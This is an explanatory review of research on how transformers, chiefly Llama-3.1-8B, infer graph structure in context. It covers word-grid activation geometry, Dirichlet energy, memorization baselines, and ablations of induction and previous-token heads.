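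In one family with 64 symbols, every sequence has its own hidden ranking of the symbols by popularity. All rows of the transition matrix favour the popular symbols, but each row also varies randomly. When a symbol appears for the first time, a model can still estimate which symbols are popular from the transitions out of other symbols. In one version of this test, an eight-layer transformer predicted 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess after 64 symbols. Across all versions, two such models stayed within 0.015 bits of the ideal predictor. In a control family without a shared ranking, the improvement over a uniform guess was below 0.0005 bits.

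Symbol counting explains part of this benefit, because popular symbols also occur more often. But when the rows varied most, a predictor that used only symbol counts was 0.21 bits worse than the ideal predictor, while the transformer was about 0.01 bits worse.

Another of their families is more like a hidden graph. Each of 16 symbols stands for a cell in a table with two rows and eight columns, and the row and column follow two independent Markov chains. The assignment of symbols to cells changes with every sequence, so the model has to discover it from the transitions. There are about 259 million assignments that make a difference. Feder and Urbanke measured the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, after 1,024 symbols:

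| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Transition counting | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143, 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040, 0.040 |
| Ideal predictor that knows the family | 0.038 |

The two-layer models did slightly worse than transition counting. The eight-layer models were so much better that they must have used the hidden table somehow. They also had more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from depth. Feder and Urbanke add that matching the ideal predictor's loss doesn't prove that a model computes the same probabilities internally.

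The learned structure can also be wrong for a new sequence. The researchers trained models on a family where each of 64 symbols always stood for the same cell of an 8×8 table, then scrambled the symbols. In one setting, the models still had an extra loss of 2.31 bits after 1,024 symbols, almost equal to the 2.30 bits for an ideal predictor with the same mistaken assumption. More context wouldn't have helped much, because the calculated limit for an endless sequence was 2.24 bits.

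D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, used one transition matrix for all sequences but varied how much each of the last few symbols influences the next. Their transformers learned the matrix during training, stored it in their weights, and estimated the hidden influences from the context.

### What a pretrained model could recognise

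These experiments show that transformers can infer a hidden process from context, and predict transitions they have not seen, when their training covered either the candidate processes or the family those processes belong to. It is much less clear what relevant training a model like Llama has had for a grid of unrelated words. There are about 2.6 trillion distinct ways to place sixteen words on a 4×4 grid, so Llama can't have stored the one in the prompt. It might have learned from maps, tables and other text that things are often arranged in grids, and then it would only have to infer the placement. Experiments on small models trained on artificial chains don't show whether ordinary text teaches this, or whether Llama would apply it to a random walk. Feder and Urbanke note that if the pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class, the kind of ideal predictor they describe does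 not exist for the model to imitate.

Park, Lubana and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-3.1 on random ten-state chains written as digits. When the prompt didn't mention a Markov process, the models' accuracy fell between that of counting symbols and that of counting transitions, and larger models did better. Random chains have no structure for a model to recognise, so the result mainly shows that Llama counted imperfectly.

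Personas are probably more familiar to a language model from training than a walk through "apple", "sand" and "math", and there is some evidence that a model recognises them. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 statements by one of three personas and built the same kind of triangle from its activations. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the statements accumulated. However, they did not intervene on these activations, and there is no exact Bayesian answer to compare the weights with.

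## Llama traces a grid of words and its activations come to resemble the grid

If a prompt introduces a new product called "strawberry", a reader will understand that the word no longer refers to the fruit. Park and colleagues asked whether a language model's representation of a familiar word changes in a similar way. Graph tracing suits this question because the experimenter decides everything about the word's new role. The prompt defines "apple", for example, only by the words next to it.

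In earlier neuroscience work, people viewed pictures in an order that followed a random walk on a graph, and brain scans showed a structured representation of the graph forming in the hippocampal–entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation. Park and colleagues looked for something similar in Llama.

### Grids, rings and honeycombs

Besides the 4×4 grid, Park and colleagues used a ring and a hexagonal lattice. In the main versions, the ring has 10 words, each with two neighbours, and the lattice has 30 words at the corners of honeycomb cells, each with at most three neighbours.

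For the ring, the input is a series of randomly drawn pairs of neighbours, such as "apple, banana" followed by "orange, onion", rather than a walk. The graph constrains only the second word of each pair, because each pair can start anywhere.

Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues repeated the main measurements on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

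### Sixteen averages on a plane

The residual stream vector at "apple" differs each time the word appears, so at each point in the context, Park and colleagues took the most recent 50 words and averaged the vectors at all occurrences of each distinct word. This gives one class-mean activation per word at each layer.

A corner word comes up only about twice in 50 steps of a walk on the 4×4 grid, and sometimes not at all. The experiment therefore used one walk starting from each word, so that every word appeared at least once. For the 4×4 grid, that makes 16 walks and an average of about 50 activations per word. The plot shows the first two principal components of the 16 words' mean activations.

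The best-known plots show Llama's activations after layer 26 of 32, for contexts of 200, 400 and 1,400 words. As the context grows, the layout of the words comes to resemble the grid, with neighbours close together. It is somewhat distorted, wide in the middle and narrow around the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to word frequency, since a walk visits each inner word twice as often as each corner word.

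The ring is a more striking example because its words, all fruits and vegetables, already have related meanings. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" are close together. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides of the ring, where the graph puts them, and a longer context makes this more pronounced. So the activations still reflect the words' usual meanings in the early layers, but mostly reflect their places in the graph in the later ones.

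Other researchers have reproduced the basic finding. Arditi, in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, found the same grid in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the model's rule-following accuracy was about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Lepori and colleagues found that activations came to match the graph in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, using grids and straight lines of 16 and 25 words. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure appeared early and then degraded.

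*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) instead trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell which pairs of words were neighbours. On layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, the probes performed well above chance for five kinds of graph, while probes given random vectors stayed near chance. There is therefore little doubt that the graph can be decoded from the activations of several models, but researchers disagree about how it comes to be encoded there and whether the model uses it.

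### The days of the week in a new order

Earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, in calendar order. To create a conflict with that order, Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring, where neighbours were not consecutive in the calendar, and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it.

After layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, so the usual order of the days accounted for more of the difference between them than the order in the prompt did. But as the context grew, the Dirichlet energy in the third and fourth components fell, which means that neighbours on the new ring moved closer together. This would be hard to explain if the model had already learned the ring in training.

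Llama's predictions changed more completely than its geometry. At first the model tended to predict days that are consecutive in the calendar. This tendency dropped very quickly, then faded more slowly as the model shifted to the new order. With enough examples, the model followed the new ring well. It can therefore trace the new graph accurately even when that graph does not dominate its activations. The model could be inferring the structure and reading the graph from the weaker components, or it could be copying by recalling which day came second in earlier pairs, which the calendar circle would not hinder.

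The experiment also shows that a plot of the first two components, the usual choice, can miss structure. Such a plot would have hidden the new ring here, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ordinary 10-word ring appeared in the second and third components. To avoid depending on the choice of components, Park and colleagues needed a measure that compares the full vectors with the graph.

### Measuring the match with Dirichlet energy

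They used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the representations of connected nodes. Write *h*ᵢ for the class-mean activation of word *i*, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Then

*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice, once in each direction.

For example, four words in a ring, A–B–C–D–A, might have representations with two entries each, at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. If the words go round the square in ring order, every edge of the graph is a side of the square, with a squared length of 4. If B and C swap places, two of the edges become diagonals, with a squared length of 8.

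| Edge | Ring order | B and C swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 8 |
| B–C | 4 | 4 |
| C–D | 4 | 8 |
| D–A | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 16 | 24 |
| Energy (each edge counted twice) | 32 | 48 |

The four points are the same in both cases, and the energy is lower when the layout matches the graph.

This comparison works only because the square stays the same size. Halving the scrambled square's sides would divide every squared distance by four and reduce its energy to 12, lower than that of the larger square in the correct order. If all four words had the same representation, the energy would be zero, even though the representations would contain no information about the graph. Park and colleagues call this the trivial solution. They point out that the energy never reached zero in their experiments and that the PCA plots show distinct points. This rules out complete collapse, but the words' representations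 could still have moved closer together overall.

They therefore also computed a standardised energy, after subtracting the mean of the representations and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, this moves a square of any size to the points (±1, ±1), so the energy is always 32 for the correct order and 48 for the scrambled one. It also rules out the trivial solution, because identical vectors have a standard deviation of zero, which can't be divided by. The results were qualitatively similar but noisier, especially on rings.

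Lepori and colleagues correct for scale by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, neighbours or not. That sum is 64 for the square, so the two orders score 0.5 and 0.75, and resizing the square doesn't change these scores. On a 4×4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs of words are neighbours. If neighbours were no closer than other pairs, the score would be 24/120 = 0.2, and a perfectly regular flat grid would score 0.0375.

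They also report a second measure, the correlation between how far apart two words are in the model's activations and how far apart they are on the grid. This measure uses every pair of words, so it reflects whether words far apart on the grid are also far apart in the activations, as well as whether neighbours are close.

### The energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues tracked energy and rule-following accuracy as the context grew. In all five models and on all three graphs, energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly. They conclude that the model learns the graph's structure before it can make valid predictions, and that this reorganisation of its activations allows it to perform the task.

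They connect this to a broader hypothesis that the model implicitly minimises an energy to find the right structure for the data. They also prove that representations that minimise the energy without collapsing will show the graph in their first two principal components. Formally, the hypothesis is only that energy falls as the context gets longer, so any process that brings neighbours closer together would satisfy it, including one that doesn't search for a structure.

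The energy falls before accuracy rises, but this doesn't settle which process is responsible either, because copying could also produce that order. On the copying account, previous-token heads add information about a neighbour at every step of a walk, even before the induction heads can reliably retrieve successors. Lepori and colleagues accept that the graph-like representations form, but found that models often failed to use them when a few other tokens came between the walk and the answer, so such a representation can evidently exist without producing correct predictions.

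The early part of the energy curve should also be read with caution. With fewer than 50 words of context, the averages include everything read so far, so they cover more activations as the context grows. Averaging more activations shrinks the chance differences between all pairs of words, so raw energy would fall over the first 50 words even if the model learned nothing about the graph.

Standardised energy corrects for general changes in scale, and it changes less than raw energy. In Park and colleagues' plots of two Llama layers for the 4×4 grid, the axes run from about 0.01 to 0.05 for raw energy and from about 0.09 to 0.13 for standardised energy. The comparison is rough, because part of the raw energy range may reflect a difference between the layers. It suggests that some of the drop in raw energy comes from a general change in scale, and a smaller part from neighbours moving closer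 together than other pairs.

The energy minimum also seems to come before the grid becomes recognisable in the PCA plots. On the 16-word grid, accuracy starts rising faster at about the 26th example, so energy should reach its minimum around then or slightly earlier, whereas the grid emerges in the plots over hundreds of words. It is unclear whether low energy or a recognisable grid would count as having learned the structure.

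### Does something click into place?

Llama's accuracy, plotted against the logarithm of context length, rises very slowly and then much faster. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where the lines meet as the transition. For the 10-word ring, the transition comes at about the 13th example.

The same two-phase pattern appeared in much larger graphs. Park and colleagues tested grids of 16 to 361 words, rings of 10 to 1,000 words and hexagonal lattices of up to 286 words. The context needed to reach the transition grew with graph size as a power law, so each doubling of the graph multiplied the necessary context by the same factor.

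Park and colleagues suggest bond percolation as a possible explanation. In this process, edges are added at random to a set of unconnected nodes. At first the edges form only small clusters, but beyond a critical density most of the nodes suddenly join into one large cluster. The model's accuracy may start to rise quickly when the edges it has seen connect most of the graph.

The energy calculation gives this some theoretical support. If a graph is in separate pieces, a model can reduce the energy to zero by giving all the words in a piece the same representation and keeping the pieces apart. The leading principal components would then show which piece a word belongs to, but not the structure within that piece. The graph could become visible only once the pieces had joined.

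Park and colleagues call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs are small by the standards of percolation theory, where sharp transitions appear only in very large networks. They say a proper test would need graph sizes that differ by at least a factor of 100.

The way the data are generated also fits percolation poorly. A random walk moves only along edges, so the part of the grid it has covered is always connected. Separate clusters never form and merge unless the model registers only some of the transitions it reads. On a large ring, the pairs do form separate clusters, but a single missing edge stops a cluster from growing in that direction. One cluster can include most of the ring only when almost every edge has appeared, so there is no critical density well below that point.

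### The memorization baselines

Park and colleagues rejected the "memorization solution" because copying would not explain why the representations reorganise and would not produce the accuracy curve they observed. Arditi disputes the first reason, since he attributes the geometry to previous-token heads. The second depends on what accuracy curve a copying model should produce.

They calculated this for a model that recalls perfectly. It scores 1 if the current word has appeared before and 0 if it hasn't. If the graph has *n* words and the context consists of *l* words drawn at random, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once is

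*p*₁ = 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ

Their second baseline requires two earlier sightings. It subtracts the chance that the word has appeared exactly once:

*p*₂ = *p*₁ − *l* × (1/*n*) × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ⁻¹

For a grid of 25 words, the formulas give:

| Words in the context | Accuracy after one sighting | Accuracy after two sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 1% |
| 25 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 87% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% |

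Park and colleagues compared these curves with Llama's accuracy on a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring. Neither curve matched Llama's accuracy, and they concluded that memorization can't explain its performance. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, Llama was generally less accurate than both baselines, which they thought might indicate a different process.

This argument rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two sightings. It doesn't rule out copying, because a model may need many sightings before it relies on what it has recalled. The add-one transition count from Edelman and colleagues' task is a good example. On a grid of 25 words, it gives the valid neighbours of a word with *d* neighbours a total probability of

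(*m* + *d*) / (*m* + 25)

after the walk has left that word *m* times. For an inner word with four neighbours, this is 5/26, or 19%, after one sighting. It is 22% after two and still only 40% after ten. This predictor does nothing except count transitions, but its accuracy is far below both baselines, so the same test would have ruled it out as well.

Llama's training on ordinary text also slows it down. In that text, "apple" is usually followed by something other than "bird", and the evidence from the prompt has to outweigh those expectations. The results with days of the week show this competition directly. Llama might also attend to the wrong occurrences of a word, or copy correctly while leaving some probability on words outside the graph. Any of these would make a copying model's accuracy rise more slowly than the baselines' accuracy.

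On the ring, the baselines overestimate how well even a perfect copying model would do. They count every appearance of a word, but if a word has only come second in its pairs, none of its neighbours has followed it within a pair, so an exact copying circuit would have no valid successor to retrieve.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the task on 3×3 and 4×4 grids with models based on designs of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Instead of using the formulas, they directly measured the share of positions where the walk has already left the current word once or twice. They interpret the resulting curves more modestly, as indicating when copying becomes possible rather than as upper bounds on what a model could learn about the graph.

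When the walk reaches a word for the first time, a model that infers the structure could still predict a step back to the previous word, so it could score above the one-sighting curve. A score clearly above the curve would be evidence against exact copying. A small margin wouldn't be enough, because the baseline scores 0 for a new word, while guessing among the 25 words would score about 13%. A score below the curve could result from either imperfect copying or slow inference of the graph.

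The two-phase shape doesn't distinguish the accounts either. On a logarithmic axis, the one-sighting curve also starts out nearly flat and then rises steeply. The rise is steepest when the context contains about as many words as the graph, so that point shifts in direct proportion to the graph's size, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The power law in Llama's transition therefore doesn't distinguish copying from percolation, though a precise measurement of its exponent might.

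### Moving a word to another place on the grid

The accuracy and energy curves are correlational, so Park and colleagues also intervened on the activations. If a walk ended at "apple", for example, they took the activation at that last word and changed its first two principal components to match the average for another word on the graph, such as "code", over the most recent 200 steps. They left the rest of the vector unchanged. If these components serve as the word's coordinates, the model should now predict neighbours of "code".

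They did this in 1,000 random contexts, with every other word in the graph as a target. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top prediction, or one of its top three, was a neighbour of the target.

| Change to the activation | Grid, top prediction | Grid, top three | Ring, top prediction | Ring, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Random vector | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
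| First two components | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| First three components | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Even without a change, the success rate is above zero because the original word and the target sometimes share a neighbour. On the grid, changing two components more than triples the rate for the top prediction, and changing three quadruples it. The total probability on the target's neighbours rises from 0.16 to 0.55 with two components changed and to 0.65 with three. The random vector has almost no effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

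An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, but changing it along only three directions is usually enough to redirect the output. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the geometry matters for prediction. Park and colleagues call their method "rather rudimentary" and describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete.

However, the intervention may simply change which word the later layers treat as the current one, rather than move a word on a map. Principal components are the directions along which the words' mean activations differ most, so they help distinguish "apple" from "code" whatever else they represent. Setting those components to their values for "code" makes an activation more like that of "code" in general.

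An induction head builds its query from this same activation. If the edited vector produces a query for "code", the head will attend to the words that followed "code" earlier in the walk and copy them. These are all neighbours of "code", so the intervention would succeed even if the model only copied transitions without using a map.

In a late layer, the edit could work even more directly. The residual stream at "code" probably already contains part of the model's prediction for the next word, so the average for "code" would too. Copying components of that average could copy some of the prediction along with anything that represents a position.

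A replication by the blogger jackransome, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, gives some reason to take this concern seriously. He compared the planes formed by the first two components in repeated runs. The planes were very similar when the words and their places stayed the same, barely aligned when he shuffled the same words around the grid, and almost unrelated when he also changed the words. Llama therefore doesn't seem to use the same directions to represent position in every grid. The directions depend on the particular words and on which of them are neighbours, so it is hard to change a word's place without changing other information about the word.

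On the other hand, the edit leaves most of the vector unchanged. The 16 class means can differ along 15 directions, and the edit changes only two or three of them, so much of what distinguishes "apple" from the other words should remain. If the model used all 15 directions equally to identify the current word, it might still identify the word as "apple" after the edit. But the first few components account for the largest differences between the class means, and nobody has measured how much the induction heads depend on them.

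A modified experiment could separate the two explanations. The walk would include steps from "phone" to "code" but none from "code" to "phone", and the experimenter would then move "apple" to the position of "code". If the model only changes which word it looks up, it would find no earlier step from "code" to "phone" and would favour the other neighbours of "code". If it reads the neighbours from a map of the grid, it should predict "phone" as well.

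## Removing attention heads and activation directions from the graph-tracing model

If Llama traces the grid by copying transitions, it should do much worse without the attention heads that do the copying. Arditi tested this in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* with Llama-3.1-8B and the 4×4 grid of words. Accuracy fell sharply, and in one condition it fell while the activations still resembled the grid. The blogger jackransome later left the heads in place and removed the activation directions in which the grid appears, which also lowered accuracy, but by less.

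### Finding the heads

Arditi used a method from Olsson and colleagues to find the induction heads among Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of its 32 layers). He gave the model a sequence of 32 random tokens twice in a row and recorded where each head attended.

A shorter version of such a sequence is "cat red sky two cat red sky two". At the second "red", in position 6, an induction head attends to "sky" in position 3, because "sky" followed "red" the first time. That is three positions back, one fewer than the length of the repeated block. With a block of 32 tokens it is 31 positions back, so a head's induction score is its average attention to that position over the second half of the sequence:

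score = (1/32) × Σ *P*(*i*, *i* − 31), for *i* from 33 to 64

Here *P*(*i*, *s*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *s*. A head that always attended fully to the right place would score 1. The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one immediately before it, over the whole sequence. Arditi averaged both scores over 32 sequences and ranked all 1,024 heads by each.

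This selection doesn't depend on the grid task, so he did not pick the heads for their effect on it. But the scores only measure where a head attends, not what it copies from there or whether it does the same thing on a random walk.

### Accuracy without the copying heads

Arditi used zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. He removed the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads from one of the two lists and averaged accuracy over 16 walks of 1,400 words, one starting from each word on the grid. As a control, he removed 32 random heads from outside the top 32 of either list and repeated this with four different sets.

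The accuracies below are approximate. The last column gives the share of the model's advantage over chance (18.75%) that each ablation eliminated.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0% |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | 7% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | 42% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | 70% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | over 42% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | 84% |

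About 3% of the heads account for most of the model's accuracy, and removing two previous-token heads lowers accuracy far more than removing 32 random heads.

Ablating the top induction heads lowers accuracy, but accuracy still rises as the context grows. If the top previous-token heads are ablated instead, it plateaus.

The two types of head differ even more in their effects on the geometry. When Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, the plot of the words' mean activations at layer 26 still looked like the grid, but removing the top 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear. He concludes that the grid is a byproduct of copying, because previous-token heads add a trace of a neighbouring word to every activation.

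The induction-head result is the more informative of the two. The grid remains visible while accuracy falls to 0.40, so a recognisable grid in the activations isn't enough for accurate predictions. This counts against the idea that the model reads valid neighbours from the grid without these heads, but the heads themselves may still read the grid. On a walk, they might match positions partly by where the words are on the grid, which a test on random tokens couldn't reveal. Arditi also judged the geometry from plots of two principal components, and the Dirichlet energy might have shown a weakening that the plots don't.

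The previous-token result does less to distinguish the two accounts. To learn that "apple" and "bird" are neighbours, the model has to move information from one word's position to the other's, and previous-token heads do this. The model needs that information whether it builds a map of the grid or copies transitions. Under both accounts, then, accuracy should stop improving without these heads, and under the structure-inference account the grid should also disappear.

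### Why some accuracy remains

After Arditi ablated 32 induction heads, the model still scored about twice chance and still learned from context. The remaining accuracy could come from a map of the graph, as the structure-inference account would suggest, or from other heads that copy transitions. Accuracy fell by a further 0.20 between ablating 4 induction heads and ablating 32, and Arditi did not test more than 32.

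*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how much copying such an ablation can miss. It measures how much better GPT-2 small predicts a block of 128 random tokens the second time the block appears. Freezing the outputs of the five heads that pass the usual test for induction heads removed 60.8% of this improvement. Freezing a group of thirty heads removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. The additional heads had almost no effect individually, but together they could do much of the copying.

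Five heads are about 3.5% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, close to the 3% that Arditi removed from Llama. The models and measures are different, but Llama could plausibly have similar backup heads. If these are weak and need many examples of a transition before they have much effect, accuracy would be lower and would rise slowly with context, as it did. Removing the previous-token heads would also disable the backups, which depend on the same information about the preceding word, and this would explain the plateau.

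*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides some direct evidence that copying depends on previous-token heads in this way. It measures how often a model's top prediction is right on artificial repeated sequences, before and after the removal of eight or nine previous-token heads:

| Model | No ablation | Previous-token heads removed | Matched random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
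| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Baseline copying was so low that removing heads could reduce it only slightly. In OLMoE, removing random heads also produced most of the drop. The Pythia results are the clearest and fit the standard description of the circuit.

Rule-following accuracy also makes it hard to tell what information an ablation has removed, because probability on words outside the grid lowers the score too. A model with an accuracy of 0.40 might put all its probability on the sixteen grid words, but 60% of it on the wrong ones. Or it might put only half its probability on grid words, but 80% of that half on the right ones. The first model has lost most of its information about which words are neighbours, whereas the second has mainly lost the information that only sixteen words are in use. Dividing the score by the total probability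 on the sixteen words would distinguish these cases.

### Is the damage specific to copying?

Zero ablation can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose a head's output along some direction is usually about 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the context. Later layers have learned to work with values near 5. Setting the output to 0 removes the information in the variation, but also gives those layers an input they have rarely or never received.

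Mean ablation avoids part of this problem by setting the output to its average, 5 in this example. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses both methods on induction heads. Its random controls are stricter than Arditi's because they exclude the 300 heads with the highest induction scores. Arditi excluded only the top 32, so his random sets may contain some weaker induction heads, which may explain part of the small drop from 0.90 to 0.85.

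Arditi's random-head control makes general damage a less likely explanation, because it shows that removing 32 heads does not by itself do serious harm. But the random heads come from all over the network, while previous-token heads must be in earlier layers than the induction heads that use their output. Zeroing an early head disturbs the input to every later layer. A better control would be random heads from the same layers with outputs of about the same size. The OLMoE result shows that the choice of control can change the conclusion.

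Kapl and colleagues used mean ablation to compare induction heads with function-vector heads in 3-billion-parameter models processing ordinary text. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two groups can overlap, so they excluded the top 2% of function-vector heads before selecting induction heads. When they ablated 9% of the heads, the harm from losing induction heads grew with token position, while the harm from losing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. Induction heads therefore seem to help models use long contexts, since removing them did this harm even though the ablation preserved their average output. Nobody has reported the same test for Llama on the grid.

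Arditi's abstract says that induction circuits can "fully" explain task performance, but the ablations also support a weaker claim than this. Removing a component can show that the model needs it, but not that the component is enough. Arditi argues on logical grounds that copying is enough, because every recalled transition is valid. To show that Llama does nothing more, he could have removed everything except the circuit and checked whether the model stayed accurate, or compared Llama's predictions with those of a copying model word by word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who think copying alone can't explain Llama's behaviour, list ablating individual heads among their next steps.

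### Removing the directions that show the grid

jackransome tested whether the model needs the grid-like part of its activations. He first had to decide which directions to remove, because the plane in which the grid appears varies slightly between walks. He chose them in three steps:

1. He ran ten walks on the same grid and found the first two principal components of the words' mean activations in each, which gave twenty directions.
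2. He applied principal component analysis to these twenty directions and kept the first three components, which accounted for 93.3% of the variation among them.
3. He removed this three-dimensional subspace from the model's activations on ten walks of 1,500 tokens, again on the same grid.

Removing the grid directions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. The grid directions therefore matter for prediction, but the model keeps about 72% of its advantage over chance without them.

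The random subspace is a weak control. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so three random directions contain on average about 0.07% (3/4,096) of an activation's squared length. The grid directions hold much more of the difference between the words, so removing them could disrupt copying even if the model doesn't use them as a map.

Park and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Arditi or jackransome. The closest thing to one is *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, which Core Francisco Park, the first author of the original study, co-wrote in September 2026. It doesn't cite Arditi, and its ablations concern a different task, but its method is more careful than jackransome's in three ways:

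- It removes only each word's difference from the average over all words. The average itself stays in place, for much the same reason as in mean ablation.
- After removing the directions that a probe uses to decode the graph, it trains a new probe on what is left and removes those directions too, for 20 rounds. A single removal could leave information about the graph elsewhere, and later layers could use it to repair the damage.
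- Its control removes random directions but scales the change to each activation so that it is as large as the change from removing the graph.

The researchers acknowledge that even this control, which accounts for the size of the disturbance, does not account for other useful information in the directions they remove. For jackransome's experiment, a good control would be three directions that distinguish the sixteen words equally well but are unrelated to the words' places on the grid.

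The remaining 69.5% accuracy also has more than one possible explanation. jackransome suggests that the model may have similar representations in other subspaces, or that the grid may have further dimensions that he did not remove. The days-of-the-week results make this plausible, since the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth components. One could test this by repeating the removal until no probe could find the grid. If accuracy then stayed at 70%, the model would evidently have another way to do the task.

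jackransome's result does count against one version of Arditi's conclusion, in which the grid-like part of the activations is a mere side effect that the model could do without. But the copying account doesn't need that version. The trace of the preceding word, which Arditi thinks produces the grid, is also what induction heads use to find earlier transitions. Removing the directions that contain it would weaken copying, even if no part of the model ever used the overall layout of the words. The model would be using the vectors that happen to form a grid, one word at a time, without using the grid as a map.

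### Combining the two ablations

If the grid directions matter only because of what previous-token heads write to them, removing the directions shouldn't do further damage once those heads are removed. jackransome tested this by combining his ablation with Arditi's.

jackransome calls the heads he removed "copy heads", a term Arditi doesn't use. They are almost certainly previous-token heads. He cites an accuracy of 55% after removing two copy heads, and gets 28% himself after removing 32. Both figures match Arditi's results for previous-token heads (below 60% and about 30%), not those for induction heads. He also expects copy heads to mix neighbouring words together, which is the role Arditi gives to previous-token heads.

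He also writes that ablating the induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry in Arditi's experiment. Arditi found that the grid survived this ablation and disappeared only when the previous-token heads were removed. The discrepancy may just be loose wording, since some researchers use "induction head" for the whole circuit. But his account omits the grid's survival, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the idea that the model reads its answers from the grid.

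With the names corrected, the results of the combined experiment are:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Grid subspace | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Both | 20% |
| Chance | 18.8% |

The 28% result replicates Arditi's main result. Removing the subspace as well lowers accuracy by another 8 percentage points, almost to chance. The effects also seemed additive when jackransome removed only the top two heads. He concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to performance, but not all of it.

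The final drop is surprisingly large. Removing the grid subspace alone eliminates 28% of the model's advantage over chance. If it had the same proportional effect after the 32 heads were removed, accuracy would fall from 28% to about 25%. Instead, it falls to 20%, which eliminates about 87% of the remaining advantage. So whatever the model still does without those heads depends more heavily on the grid subspace than its normal performance does.

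That could be a map or what is left of the copying. Other heads may still attend partly to the previous token, and their weaker traces would be easier to disrupt. The subspace also contains information about the current word, which an induction head needs for its query. This information comes from the word's own embedding and doesn't depend on previous-token heads. The additional drop is therefore expected on either account. Differences of a few points this close to chance are also hard to interpret, because a badly damaged model may put probability on words outside the grid.

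Removing the grid subspace together with the induction heads would be a more useful combination, since Arditi found that the grid survives without those heads. If the remaining accuracy of 0.40 came from backup copying, it should depend on which transitions the model had already seen, but if it came from a map, the model should also favour valid neighbours that had never followed the current word.

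### When copying becomes possible

These ablation studies mostly measure accuracy late in the walk, when the model has seen nearly every transition many times. Kapl and colleagues looked at accuracy over the whole walk, including the early part, where many words have no earlier transition to copy. They compared this accuracy curve with how often one or two earlier transitions were available.

Early in the walks, measuring directly how often copying is possible gives a considerably different result from Park and colleagues' formula. A walk on a 4×4 grid returns immediately to the word it has just left about a third of the time. After "apple bird apple", an exact copying circuit can already retrieve "bird", so copying is possible at the third word in about a third of walks. The formula gives 12% because it treats the words as independent random draws. A word's average gap between visits depends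 only on how common the word is, so some longer gaps must balance these quick returns. Copying therefore becomes possible earlier than the formula implies for some words and later for others.

The experiment was also much larger than Arditi's. Each of its 200 trials put new common nouns on the grid and ran one walk starting from each word, for a total of 3,200 walks on the 4×4 grid. Each model read as many words as its context allowed, up to 2,048 or 4,096.

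Kapl and colleagues were mainly interested in how a model's construction affects in-context learning. They compared conventional transformers with depth-grown and looped models. A depth-grown model starts training with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them until it reaches full depth. A looped model runs a block of layers more than once for each prediction. Duplicating layers also duplicates their induction heads. In the 3-billion-parameter grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original layers, and ten of the twelve came from two of those four.

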